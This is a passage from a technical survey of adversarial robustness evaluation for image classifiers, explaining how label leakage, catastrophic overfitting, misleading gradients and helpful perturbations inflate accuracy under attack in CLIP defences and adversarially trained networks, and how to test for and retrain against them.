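If αu is greater than 1, the correction overshoots after a true-label attack and leaves the image with a higher margin than it had when clean. Take s = −1, D = 8, u = 0.5 and α = 2.4. The true-label attack moves the margin from −1 to −9, and the correction raises it to 0.6, so the image is now classified correctly. Without an attack, D is 0 and the margin stays at −1, so the image is still misclassified. A predicted-label attack pushes away from the wrong class and raises the margin to 7, but the correction then overshoots in the other direction, to −2.6, and the image is misclassified again.

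The overshoot D(αu − 1) grows with D, so a stronger attack can produce more right answers, as long as the noise still undoes enough of the attack.

### The measurement on twelve datasets

Malik and colleagues tested two published defences of this type. AOM corrects every input, while Defend-CLIP corrects only inputs whose features react to noise the way attacked images' features tend to. They used 142,606 test images from 12 datasets, ranging from pets and aircraft to textures and satellite pictures. The attack was ten-step PGD with the true label. CLIP's average accuracy on clean images was 66.5%.

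The middle columns below use a correction strength α of 2.4 and the noise scale that worked best at each epsilon. The minimum shares are calculated from the accuracies, as for the ImageNet network earlier. The last column shows Defend-CLIP with its published settings.

| Epsilon (0-to-1 scale) | Accuracy under attack | Minimum share of misclassified images that turned right | Inflation at published settings |
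|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 73.5% | 21% | 3.7 points |
| 4/255 | 81.9% | 46% | 4.5 points |
| 8/255 | 80.6% | 42% | 2.3 points |
| 16/255 | 85.3% | 56% | 0.5 points |

At 16/255, accuracy was 18.8 points above the clean level, and CLIP had misclassified only 33.5% of the clean images. Even if every image it had classified correctly stayed correct under attack, at least 56% (18.8/33.5) of the misclassified ones must have become correct. Malik and colleagues report from a direct count that about two-thirds did at the peak. In the unattacked control, only a handful became correct at any noise scale.

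The inflation is smaller at the published settings because Defend-CLIP uses a fixed noise scale and an α of only 1.2. The leak count peaks at an intermediate noise scale, since less noise undoes too little of the attack and more noise also destroys the direction. The peak moves to larger noise scales as epsilon grows. A noise scale that works well at an epsilon of 4/255 is too small at 16/255, where the defence leaks little and defends poorly.

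The 66.5% figure weights every dataset equally, although they range from 1,880 to 30,607 images. Multiplying each dataset's size by its error rate and adding the results gives about 42,700 misclassified images, about 15,500 of them satellite pictures from EuroSAT. A pooled leak count therefore depends heavily on how the correction behaves on satellite pictures. Malik and colleagues found that the inflation was largest on datasets where CLIP makes many errors, as expected if those errors cause it.

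The control may also have a weakness. Defend-CLIP normally leaves about three-quarters of correctly classified clean images unchanged because they don't look attacked. If that filter was on during the unattacked run, the count would be low partly because some images never received a correction. Malik and colleagues describe sending the clean images directly through the correction, which suggests that the filter was off, but anyone repeating the test should confirm this.

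### Whether the extra right answers are real

*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) had already reported higher accuracy under attack than on clean images. Its defence makes five altered copies of the image, one flipped and four rotated, and checks whether the copies' features all shift in a similar direction. If they do, it moves the original feature by seven times the average shift. (The formulas as printed would move the feature away from the copies, probably because of a sign error.) Averaged over 13 datasets, undefended CLIP classified 62.6% of clean images correctly. With the defence, accuracy was 60.2% on clean images and 80.9% under ten-step PGD with an epsilon of 4/255.

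The oddest result was on Country211, where the model has to identify the country where a photograph was taken. CLIP correctly identified the country for 15.3% of clean photographs, while the defended system did so for 65.6% of attacked ones. A flip and four rotations seem unlikely to account for such a large improvement.

Su and Balogh suspected that the attack carried information about the true label, so they varied how much of that information the attack could use. They ran five attacks on six of the datasets, on which undefended CLIP averages 60.8% accuracy on clean images.

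| Attack | Average accuracy with the defence |
|---|---|
| PGD with the true label, epsilon 4/255 | 81.4% |
| The same, epsilon 127.5/255 | 88.7% |
| The same at 4/255, stopping once CLIP is wrong | 54.1% |
| PGD that moves the feature as far as possible, using no label | 37.5% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 35.4% |

The result at 127.5/255 is the most telling. An attack with that budget can turn every picture grey, so no classifier could really be 88.7% robust to it. The extra budget must therefore have made the task easier for the defence.

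The three weaker-label attacks support the hypothesis but don't isolate it, because they change the attack's objective or length as well as the label. They may also produce shifts that the defence fails to detect. Average accuracy under all three attacks falls below clean accuracy, and Su and Balogh write that the excess over clean accuracy disappears completely, but it remains on DTD, a dataset of textures. With early stopping, accuracy on DTD was 49.7%, against 40.6% for CLIP on clean images, so at least 15% of the textures misclassified before the attack were classified correctly after it. Early stopping still uses the true label for as long as the attack runs, and even one step may be enough to encode it.

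They also argue that the defence doesn't depend entirely on label information, because its scores under the weaker-label attacks are similar to or better than those of rival defences. But the rivals' scores come from ordinary true-label PGD, so the comparison mixes different attacks.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, interpret a similar result more favourably. Their defence, directional bias-guided defence (DBD), applies 31 transformations to each image, including crops, blurs and JPEG compression. It keeps the 16 copies on which CLIP is most confident and averages their shifts. If the shifts agree closely, it moves the original feature 2.5 times as far as the average. With DBD, the largest CLIP model they tested on ten datasets had 67.8% accuracy on clean images and 93.8% after 100-step PGD with an epsilon of 4/255.

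Liu and colleagues then split the images by whether CLIP had classified them correctly before the attack. Between 84.6% and 95.83% of the initially misclassified images, depending on the dataset, were classified correctly after it. They conclude that the defence "genuinely corrects errors", but acknowledge that the attack leaks information about the correct class.

The word "genuinely" has some justification, since the defence never receives the label and the attack is a standard one. A real attacker who knows what a picture shows might well run that attack on CLIP's public weights without knowing that a defence exists. The defended system would then classify the picture correctly, even if CLIP could not. Liu and colleagues also found that the correction had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the direction back to the clean feature and about 0.9 with the direction to the centre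 of the true class. But a return to the clean feature would only restore CLIP's original mistake, so the correction still has to overshoot that feature to reach the true class.

Malik and colleagues object that an attacker has no reason to attack an image that CLIP already gets wrong. The tester attacks it anyway, using the image's true label, and counts the resulting correct answer as a success for the defence. Nobody could improve a classifier this way in practice, because repeating it on a new photograph would require knowing the photograph's class.

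Liu and colleagues' own experiments largely confirm that the extra correct answers depend on the attack using the true labels. When they repeated the attack on six datasets with CLIP's predicted labels instead, accuracy with the defence fell from 92.4% to 66.8%, just below CLIP's clean accuracy of 67.5%.

For five of these datasets, the published figures can also be used to estimate how the attacks affected the images that were misclassified beforehand. The initially correct images should contribute equally to both scores, apart from the effect of any random start. Caltech101 has 2,465 test images, and the percentages imply that CLIP misclassified 144 of them before the attack. After the true-label attack, 138 of those 144 were classified correctly, along with 2,312 of the others. The predicted-label score of 94.12% corresponds to 2,320 correct images, and subtracting the same 2,312 leaves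 only about eight from the initially misclassified group.

| Dataset | Misclassified when clean | Of these, right after true-label attack | Of these, right after predicted-label attack (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 5.8% | 95.8% | 6% |
| Pets | 9.7% | 90.1% | 2% |
| Flower102 | 27.0% | 93.1% | 0% |
| DTD | 46.8% | 84.6% | 1% |
| UCF101 | 33.0% | 90.1% | 1% |

(The appendix labels these predicted-label runs with an epsilon of 1/255 instead of 4/255. A separate Caltech101 experiment at 4/255 gives the same score, so the larger value is probably right.)

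Almost every correction disappears when the attack encodes the wrong answer. Malik and colleagues' control lacks this third run, which supports their explanation better than the unattacked run does because it keeps the displacement and changes only the label. Liu and colleagues are right that the defence turns errors into right answers, but those answers come from the attack, so they should not count towards a robustness score.

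Their defence still does well without the extra answers. Under the predicted-label attack, it preserved nearly all of CLIP's correct answers, while R-TPT, another defence that adjusts CLIP's text prompts, averaged only 51.3%.

### Attacking only the images that were right

As a remedy, Malik and colleagues propose attacking only the images that CLIP classifies correctly when clean and passing the rest through the defence unattacked. When they rescored their experiments so that only initially correct images could count, no setting exceeded 66.5%.

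This removes the false gains, but the remaining attacks still encode the true label. The remedy therefore misses the same leakage as the predicted-label attack, and an adversarially trained network that always predicted the encoded label would still look perfectly robust.

The rescored results for AOM suggest that the problem occurs in practice. AOM's correction damages many clean images, so the complete system has a clean accuracy of only 50.6%. Its accuracy was 55.9% under PGD at 1/255, with only the images CLIP initially classified correctly attacked. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 55.1% on clean images to 74.3% under attack at 4/255. Malik and colleagues write that a defended model can't be more accurate under attack than the same model is on clean data, and AOM still fails that standard. Comparing its results with the 66.5% ceiling doesn't reveal the failure, because that ceiling is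 for CLIP without the defence. Splitting the images by whether the complete system classified them correctly before the attack would reveal it.

Their own defence, ReACT-CLIP, which adapts the noise scale to each image, also retains a warning sign. On EuroSAT, its accuracy under the repaired protocol rises with every increase in epsilon:

| Epsilon (0-to-1 scale) | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
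|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on EuroSAT | 26.0% | 36.8% | 38.5% | 40.5% |

Malik and colleagues say scores are lower at 1/255 because weak attacks are hard to tell from clean images, so the defence leaves some uncorrected. On EuroSAT, it missed 16% of the attacked images at 1/255 and none at 16/255. Since CLIP classifies 42.6% of the clean images correctly, the missed images could account for at most about 7 points of the 14.6-point gap. The rest may come from a clearer label direction in stronger attacks, or from a correction that is poorly tuned for weak ones.

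To find out how much accuracy on the initially correct images depends on the encoded label, the tester has to encode a wrong label. Su and Balogh's attack towards a wrong class comes close to this. On CIFAR-10, CLIP misclassifies about 15% of clean images. Defended accuracy was 91.8% under the true-label attack, so at least 90% of the initially correct images were still classified correctly. Under the wrong-class attack, accuracy was 53.5%, so at most 63% of them were. The defence evidently relies on something specific to the true-label attack even for images that CLIP initially classified correctly, though the cause could be that the wrong-class attack is harder to detect.

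The repaired score also applies only to an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. In all three studies, the main attacks target CLIP alone, and the correction comes afterwards.

The images the model misclassified before the attack are therefore worth keeping for diagnosis, even if the tester leaves them out of the robustness score. Dropping them altogether would discard the clearest sign of a leak without fixing the leak.

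### Multi-step attacks can carry a readable label

Kurakin and colleagues found no label leakage under multi-step attacks, but the CLIP studies still recovered the label on a large scale with ten or 100 steps. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the multi-step attack leaked more label information than the single-step one. Their defence scored 75.2% under FGSM and 92.4% under 100-step PGD on the same six datasets, although its settings differed between the two.

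The claim that multi-step attacks don't leak is therefore wrong as a general rule. It may still hold for the case Kurakin and colleagues tested, an adversarially trained network facing an attack on itself, because such an attack can avoid any perturbation that the network classifies correctly. In the CLIP studies, the attack follows only CLIP's gradient, so it can't adjust to a later correction.

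The toy model suggested the same explanation. The CLIP results make it more likely than Kurakin and colleagues' conjecture about unpredictable perturbations, because 100 steps with ordinary flips, rotations and noise were enough to find the direction. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on Caltech101 also fell from 99.4% to 1.3% when the attack could follow gradients through the defence.

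Label leakage can affect a score even when the attack takes many steps. This matters most when a system processes the image or its features after the part that the attack targets. In that case, the tester should follow the images the model got wrong before the attack under both the single-step and multi-step attacks.

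## Telling label leakage from other kinds of false robustness

Label leakage is only one of the faults that can make a score under attack too high. The attack may be too weak for the network, or the network's gradients may be misleading. The perturbation may even push the model towards the right answer. Some of these faults don't show up in any leakage test, while others produce results very similar to those of a leak.

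### Robustness to the training attack only

Tramèr and colleagues found that a network can learn to weaken a single-step attack without any label leaking. It may then still have no defence against other attacks within the same perturbation budget. For their main ImageNet results, Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 on the single-step least-likely-class attack, which never uses the true label. The network classified 77.6% of clean images correctly, and between 73.5% and 74.5% after the same attack at epsilons from 2 to 16 (0-to-255 scale). The ratio of adversarial to clean accuracy was about 0.95 throughout, so this comparison showed no sign of leakage.

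They then attacked the network in many small steps instead of one. The measurements come from 140,000 training steps, and the ordinary network had no adversarial training.

| Multi-step attack | Network | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least-likely class | Adversarially trained | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| Least-likely class | Ordinary | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
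| True label | Adversarially trained | 77.4% | 30.0% | 25.2% | 23.5% | 23.2% |
| True label | Ordinary | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

At an epsilon of 2, the multi-step attack takes only two or three steps of one brightness level each, but it lowered accuracy from over 70% to 29.1%. The adversarially trained network was 5.8 points more accurate than the ordinary one at that epsilon and less than one point more accurate at 16. When the multi-step attack used the true label, the adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the ordinary one at every epsilon.

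Passing a leakage test shows only that a network isn't using the encoded label, not that it is robust. When a network resists only its training attack, the accuracy ratio tends to stay a little below 1 and agreement with a random wrong label stays near its baseline, so it passes the test. The tester has to run a stronger attack to find the fault.

The choice of multi-step attack also matters. At an epsilon of 16, accuracy was 23.2% under the true-label version but 1.5% under the least-likely-class version. Leakage can't explain the gap, because it also occurs in the ordinary network. It is safer to run several multi-step attacks and count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them.

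A check that takes less compute is to shorten the single step. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* found that, in a collapsed network, a small FGSM perturbation causes more errors than a full-sized one. The tester can reuse one gradient per image and try steps such as a quarter, half and three quarters of epsilon. If accuracy is lower at one of these sizes than at full epsilon, the full step is overshooting. This doesn't show whether a label has leaked, because the toy model was also most vulnerable to a perturbation smaller than epsilon.

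### Catastrophic overfitting

Catastrophic overfitting leaves a network in much the same state as label leakage, but it happens suddenly, often after many epochs of real progress. Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced the name in *Fast Is Better Than Free* (2020) while investigating why FGSM training had failed for so many researchers. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 8/255 (0-to-1 scale), tested them with 50-step PGD from ten random starting points, and averaged the results over three seeds.

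| FGSM attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| From the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| From a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| From a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| From a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Clean accuracy does not reveal the collapse, since a collapsed network has the highest clean accuracy in the table. The training curves are much more informative, because accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero within a couple of epochs as accuracy under FGSM jumps. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* stresses that the network has overfitted to the weaker attack, not to the training images.

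In robust overfitting, a network keeps improving on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) observed this in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* when they trained a network with PGD for 200 epochs. Its accuracy on attacked test images peaked at 47.8% at epoch 108 and declined gradually to 42.5%. Robust overfitting inflates a score only if the tester measures it on training images, whereas catastrophic overfitting also inflates the FGSM score on held-out images.

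To detect the collapse as it happens, Wong and colleagues attack one batch of 128 training images at the end of each epoch, using five-step PGD from one starting point. If the true accuracy is 40%, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, which is too large to detect a slow decline but small enough to detect a fall to zero. The check takes little compute and lets a developer stop training before the collapse. The final score should still come from a stronger attack on the full test set.

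The size of the perturbations can also help identify a collapsed network. When Wong and colleagues plotted how far PGD moved each pixel, they found that most changes were near the limits of the budget in a robust network, but more fell in between in a collapsed one. They suggest that FGSM from a clean image moves pixels by the full epsilon or not at all, so the network learns to resist only those values.

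The collapse can also happen when the training attack stops working because its perturbations shrink. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports this with a single step of DeepFool, an attack that estimates the distance to a decision boundary and moves that far. The average pixel change of the training attack is therefore worth recording alongside the accuracies.

One training run may not be representative. Wong and colleagues repeated an older random-start version of FGSM training on MNIST with ten seeds, at an epsilon of 0.3 (0-to-1 scale). Accuracy under attack averaged 34.6%, with a standard deviation of 36.1 points. Their own version averaged 86.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points.

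### How far catastrophic overfitting overlaps with leakage

In *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM at 8/255 and followed individual training images through a collapse. They sorted the images into five groups by how the predictions changed under attack. Initially correct images either stayed correct or became wrong. Initially misclassified images kept the same wrong answer, changed to a different one, or became correct.

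The collapse came at epoch 91. FGSM then caused few new errors, and the classifier labeled most of the initially misclassified images correctly under attack. Gui and colleagues call this "label flipping". Testers look for the same pattern in initially misclassified images when checking for label leakage.

They explain it as an imbalance in training, in which the attack ends up lowering the loss it should raise. This describes the outcome well enough but doesn't identify what information the network is using. They attacked only with the true label, so we can't tell from their counts whether the answers follow the label. The random-label experiments of He and colleagues provide that evidence for other collapsed networks.

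Another of their experiments is consistent with the label playing a role. Training was less stable, and the network less robust, when they attacked only the misclassified training images than when they attacked only the correctly classified ones. The encoded label gives the network new information only on images it misclassifies, so the network would gain most from learning to use the label there. But misclassified images are also harder and more often ambiguous, which could destabilise training by itself.

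For each class, Wei and colleagues computed how much each feature in the last layer contributed to the class score on attacked images. They compared every pair of classes by cosine similarity and added up the positive values, which could total at most 90 with ten classes. In PGD training, the total was 25.6 at the most robust epoch and 9.0 at the end. After catastrophic overfitting, it fell to 2.1, so the classes had almost no features in common.

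A network that uses a perturbation to identify the class might well look like this, with separate features for each class. Wei and colleagues instead think the network has lost useful features that classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. The total is also low in networks with no adversarial training, so a low total isn't enough to identify a leak.

Zhao and colleagues (2026) and Pan (2026) disagree about whether the label plays a part in the collapse. A sudden drop in accuracy under a multi-step attack identifies catastrophic overfitting, but only changing the encoded label can show whether leakage is part of it.

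### Gradients that mislead the attacker

A multi-step attack exposes the faults described so far, but it depends on the gradient at every step. Some defences round off values inside the network, which leaves no useful gradient, and others make the gradient almost vanish or add randomness to it. An attack can then take a hundred steps without finding an adversarial example.

The usual comparisons help little in this case. The results resemble those of the invented network on which the attack had no effect, and the multi-step attack fails too. A truly robust network could produce nearly the same results, so the tester has to examine the attack.

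*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a binarization test for this. It plants an adversarial example, so that one is certain to exist, then checks whether the attack finds it. For each test image, the test works as follows.

1. Draw random points around the image, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its edge.
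2. Pass them all through the network and record the features that reach the last layer.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one that has two classes, and train it to separate the inner points from the edge points perfectly. If that proves impossible, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores cover about the same range as the original ones.
5. Run the original attack on this new classifier, starting from the clean image.
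6. Try about as many random points as the attack made queries, for comparison.

The new classifier puts the clean image in the inner class and every edge point in the other class. Because every edge point is a permitted perturbation, a competent attack should succeed. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. If the random search succeeds nearly as often as the attack, the test was too easy for a high score to be good evidence that the attack is competent. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds.

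Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and it flagged 11. Other researchers had already broken nine of those, and Zimmermann's team broke the remaining two.

- In the first, by Sarkar and colleagues, the attack scored 0.04. The evaluation code had left the batch normalisation statistics unfrozen. After Zimmermann and colleagues froze them and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0, and the defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.
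- In the second, by Yang and colleagues, a detector was supposed to reject attacked images, but the attack ignored it and scored 0.26. A new attack that also tried to avoid detection scored 0.99 and cut the reported robustness from 99% to below 12%.

All 13 evaluations turned out to be flawed, so 11 out of 13 measures how often the test catches a bad evaluation. It doesn't measure how common bad evaluations are or how often the test raises a false alarm. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, although each had greatly reduced its defence's accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues take this to mean that even stronger attacks may exist. A failed test is therefore a reason to distrust a high robustness score, but any errors the attack found are still valid.

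One of the two misses is directly relevant to leakage. The evaluation of a defence by Sen and colleagues used a predicted-label attack, which raised the model's score by correcting some of its mistakes. The binarization test couldn't detect this because its two-class network classifies every clean image correctly, so the predicted label is always the true one. Switching to the true label drastically reduced the defence's accuracy.

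Kurakin and colleagues recommend using the predicted label in the attack to protect against leakage, while Zimmermann and colleagues treat this as a bug. Their advice conflicts only for images that the model misclassifies before the attack. A tester can keep the predicted-label attack and count all those images as errors, which prevents both kinds of inflation for those images.

In the other miss, random search succeeded on more than 75% of images, so the test was too easy to reveal a weak attack.

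Passing the test doesn't rule out leakage. The test replaces the last layer, including the class weights through which the label enters the gradient. If a network has learned to respond to an encoded "cat" label, the test may not detect this once the cat class is gone.

### A recent case: purifiers

Misleading gradients remain a problem for purifiers, defences that clean up an image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. Many use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures. Some run a small optimisation on every image, so an attacker has to follow the gradient back through every step. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) warn that attacks which skip part of this calculation can give "severely inflated robustness estimates".

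Their comparison tables show how much measured accuracy depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the purifier DiffPure has 81.4% accuracy under an attack that approximates the backward pass, but 51.3% under PGD aimed at the purifier and classifier together. For a later purifier, Score-Opt-N, the figures are 90.1% and 65.6%. Neither purifier was trained on attacked images paired with their labels, so learned leakage probably doesn't explain the higher scores.

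TARO, a purifier proposed by Wesego and Rooshenas, combines the outputs of a diffusion model at several noise levels. Its two-level version scored 88.3% under PGD, which used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purifier. It scored 71.1% under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with gradients computed through the full process. The AutoAttack test used only 128 images, so its margin of error is about 8 points either way, but the 17-point gap is about twice that. The two tests used different attacks as well as different gradients, so the approximation may not account for the whole gap.

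Wesego and Rooshenas also tested whether the defence was blocking gradients. TARO treats part of its calculation as fixed, and removing that restriction lowered the three-level version's accuracy only from 88.6% to 87.1%. This suggests that the restriction doesn't explain most of the robustness, but the test used the same PGD evaluation as before, so it probably can't reveal errors from the one-step approximation. The two-level version with a learned model of adversarial perturbations kept 87.5% accuracy under the full AutoAttack test, which is better evidence for that variant.

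### Perturbations built to make a model right

Accuracy can also rise because someone chose the perturbation to raise it. In *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (AAAI 2022), Tao, Feng and colleagues use the term "hypocritical example" for a misclassified image that has been perturbed, within epsilon, so that the model classifies it correctly. They build one by running PGD with the true label but stepping in the direction that lowers the loss.

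On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this raised the accuracy of a normally trained ResNet-18 from 94.4% to 100%. A ResNet-18 trained on random labels rose from 9.8%, no better than guessing, to 100%. An untrained simple network with random weights went from 8.56% to 99.56%.

The untrained network can't have learned to recognise anything. The true label determines the perturbation, as it does in a leak, but here the perturbation raises the score of the right class. Tao and colleagues worry that someone could tamper with test images in this way to get a bad model approved. A tester who receives images from someone else should therefore regenerate the attacks from the original images.

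They also define a hypocritical risk, the share of images that some permitted perturbation would make the model classify correctly. If e is the error rate on clean images and h is the risk among the misclassified ones, the highest accuracy that any perturbations could produce is

1 − e(1 − h)

With an error rate of 20% and an h of 50%, the limit is 90%. A leak can't raise accuracy beyond this limit either, since it also works through perturbations within the budget. A high h isn't evidence of a leak, though, because helpful perturbations can exist even if an attack meant to do harm doesn't produce them.

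A tester who gets the sign of the gradient step wrong can create hypocritical examples by accident. The results look very much like a leak. Accuracy rises above the clean level when the step uses the true label and returns to the clean level when it uses the predicted label. When the step uses a random wrong label, the model often predicts that label.

Two checks distinguish label leakage from an attack with the wrong sign. The first is to run the attack on a network trained without adversarial examples. If the sign is wrong, this network is also more accurate on attacked inputs than on clean ones, and the gap grows with more attack steps. The second is to take about a hundredth of the full step and measure the probability of the class encoded in the perturbation. A correct attack lowers that probability at first, even in a leaking network, where it recovers only as the step gets longer.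 If the sign is wrong, the probability rises from the start.

### Causes and test results

The table gives the typical result for each cause. More than one cause can be present, and a collapsed network in particular may fit two rows. "Agreement" means agreement with a random wrong label.

| Cause | Single-step attack, true label | Single-step attack, predicted label | Agreement | Multi-step attack | Test that separates it |
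|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real but partial robustness | Clearly below clean accuracy | Similar or somewhat higher | At or below baseline | Somewhat lower than single-step | Several strong attacks agree, and each passes the binarization test |
| Label leakage | Often above clean accuracy, but can be below | Often close to clean accuracy | Well above baseline | Usually low, but can be high if a later correction uses the label | Encode a wrong label and see whether the answer follows it |
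| Robustness to the training attack only | A little below clean accuracy | Similar | Near baseline | Close to that of an ordinary network | Compare single-step and multi-step versions of the training attack |
| Catastrophic overfitting | Jumps during training, sometimes above clean accuracy | Often close to clean accuracy | Above baseline in some networks | Falls suddenly to about zero | Run five-step PGD on a small batch after every epoch |
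| Misleading gradients | Slightly below clean accuracy | Similar | Near baseline | Also high | Run the binarization test, then attack with gradients through the whole system |
| Perturbations that help the model | Above clean accuracy, up to 100% | Equal to clean accuracy | High, even in an ordinary network | Even higher than single-step | Take a very short step and check whether the encoded class becomes more probable |

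## Retraining without leakage and testing again

When the tests point to label leakage, changing the test attack gives a more accurate score but doesn't change the network, so the developer has to retrain it. The network can still be trained to predict the true label, and only the way the training attack perturbs the images needs to change.

A copy of the network saved early, before adversarial training began, is a good starting point for the new run, which doesn't have to start from random weights. Kurakin and colleagues trained on clean images alone for the first 10,000 steps, then reused that partly trained network in many experiments. Delaying adversarial training by up to 40,000 steps changed final accuracy on clean images by no more than 0.2 percentage points, though longer delays lowered accuracy under large perturbations by up to 4%.

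### Replacing the true label in training

The simplest repair is to compute the training attack from something other than the true label, such as the model's predicted or least likely class. This adds almost no computation, because FGSM's forward pass already gives both classes. Kurakin and colleagues compared nine kinds of training perturbation on ImageNet after 90,000 steps. Epsilon is on the 0-to-255 scale.

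| Perturbation in training | Clean | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| FGSM, true label | 74.9% | 79.3% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| FGSM, predicted label | 76.4% | 43.2% | 42.0% | 40.9% | 40.0% |
| One step that evens out the predicted probabilities | 76.4% | 62.8% | 61.7% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| One step towards a random class | 76.4% | 73.0% | 75.4% | 76.5% | 72.5% |
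| One step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 75.1% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| True-label gradient, scaled by its length* | 76.8% | 44.0% | 33.2% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| True-label gradient, scaled by its largest entry* | 75.6% | 52.2% | 39.7% | 30.9% | 25.0% |
| Random noise, plus or minus epsilon | 76.5% | 38.8% | 36.6% | 35.0% | 32.7% |
| Random noise, normal distribution | 76.6% | 38.3% | 36.0% | 34.4% | 31.8% |

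Most rows in the table show accuracy under true-label FGSM. The two rows with an asterisk show accuracy under the least-likely-class attack, so they aren't comparable with the rest. Leakage inflates the scores of the network trained on true-label FGSM.

Training with the predicted label raised accuracy by only 2.5 to 3.3 points over no adversarial training. The small gain is surprising because the predicted-label and true-label attacks are identical on every training image that the network classifies correctly, and Kurakin and colleagues don't explain it. They recommend testing with the predicted label but training with a random or least likely class, which gave 72% to 77% accuracy.

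With those two choices, accuracy was no longer far above the clean level, but the resulting networks weren't sound. Accuracy still rose between epsilons of 2 and 8, and a multi-step attack later reduced the accuracy of a network trained with the least likely class to 1.5%. Evening out the probabilities was the only label-free option that both helped substantially and produced accuracy that fell with every increase in epsilon. Its scores were lower, but without a multi-step attack in the comparison, we can't tell whether it was less robust.

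### Objectives that use no label

An attack can also try to change the network's output without naming any class. One way to measure the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities on the clean image x and the attacked image x′:

KL = Σₖ pₖ(x) · log(pₖ(x) / pₖ(x′))

It is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. Virtual adversarial training penalises this divergence, and TRADES, another adversarial training method, adds it to the ordinary loss on the clean image:

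loss = J(x, y) + β · KL

Here β sets the weight of the penalty. The attack maximizes the KL divergence over x′, starting from a random point because the gradient is zero at the clean image. The true label appears only in the clean loss, so training never directly rewards the network for matching an attacked image to its label.

Training that penalizes divergence between a network's clean and adversarial predictions could still reward a shortcut similar to label leakage. If the perturbation revealed the network's clean prediction, the network could keep the divergence low by repeating that prediction, without being robust. On training images that prediction is usually the true label, so a developer who trains this way should still run the random-label test afterwards.

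*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) uses feature scattering, a method that perturbs a whole batch of images together.

1. Move each clean image to a random point within epsilon.
2. Run the clean and moved batches through the network and record the class scores, which serve as features.
3. Compute a cost for every pair of a clean and a moved image, equal to one minus the cosine similarity of their features.
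4. Find the cheapest way to match the two batches. Its total cost is the optimal-transport distance.
5. Shift the pixels in the direction that increases this distance, staying within epsilon.
6. Train the network on the resulting images with their true labels.

With fᵢ for the features of clean image i and f′ⱼ for those of moved image j, the distance is

D = minimum over T of Σᵢⱼ Tᵢⱼ · (1 − cos(fᵢ, f′ⱼ))

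where Tᵢⱼ is how much of clean image i the matching assigns to moved image j. Suppose a batch has two images, and each moved image costs 0.2 to match with its own original and 0.9 with the other. The distance is 0.2. If the attack makes each image resemble the other original at a cost of 0.1, the matching swaps them and the distance drops to 0.1. The attack therefore has to move the features away from the whole clean batch.

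Zhang and Wang argue that this avoids leakage because the distance is computed without labels. They compared it with other perturbations on CIFAR-10, keeping the rest of training the same. Epsilon was 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The CW attack is PGD with a loss based on the gap between the true class's score and the highest other score.

| Perturbation in training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 100 steps | CW, 100 steps |
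|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95.3% | 75.7% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| True-label attack | 86.9% | 64.4% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Feature distance, each image matched only to its own original | 87.4% | 66.3% | 56.0% | 50.6% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 78.4% | 68.6% | 60.6% |

The attack in the third row uses no labels, but training on it beats training on the true-label attack by only 1.5 points under PGD and 0.3 under CW. Most of the gain from feature scattering must therefore come from matching across the batch. The network trained on the true-label attack also scored far below its clean accuracy under FGSM, so it showed no obvious leak. This comparison gives little reason to expect that removing the label will make a network robust.

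The 60.6% may be too high. Switching the attack's loss from PGD's to CW's lowered the score by 8 points, and by almost 16 on CIFAR-100, whereas a PGD-trained network's score changed by less than a point on either dataset. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, going from 20 to 100 PGD steps cut accuracy from 62.9% to 52.0%. A score that depends this much on the attack could fall further under a stronger one such as AutoAttack, which these tests predate.

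### Multi-step training and safer single steps

Another option is to keep the true label but train with PGD, which can move away from perturbations that help the network. Kurakin and colleagues tried this on ImageNet, but it took a lot of computation, the network didn't become robust, and clean accuracy fell significantly. They suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. On CIFAR-10, PGD training works but takes several times as long as FGSM training.

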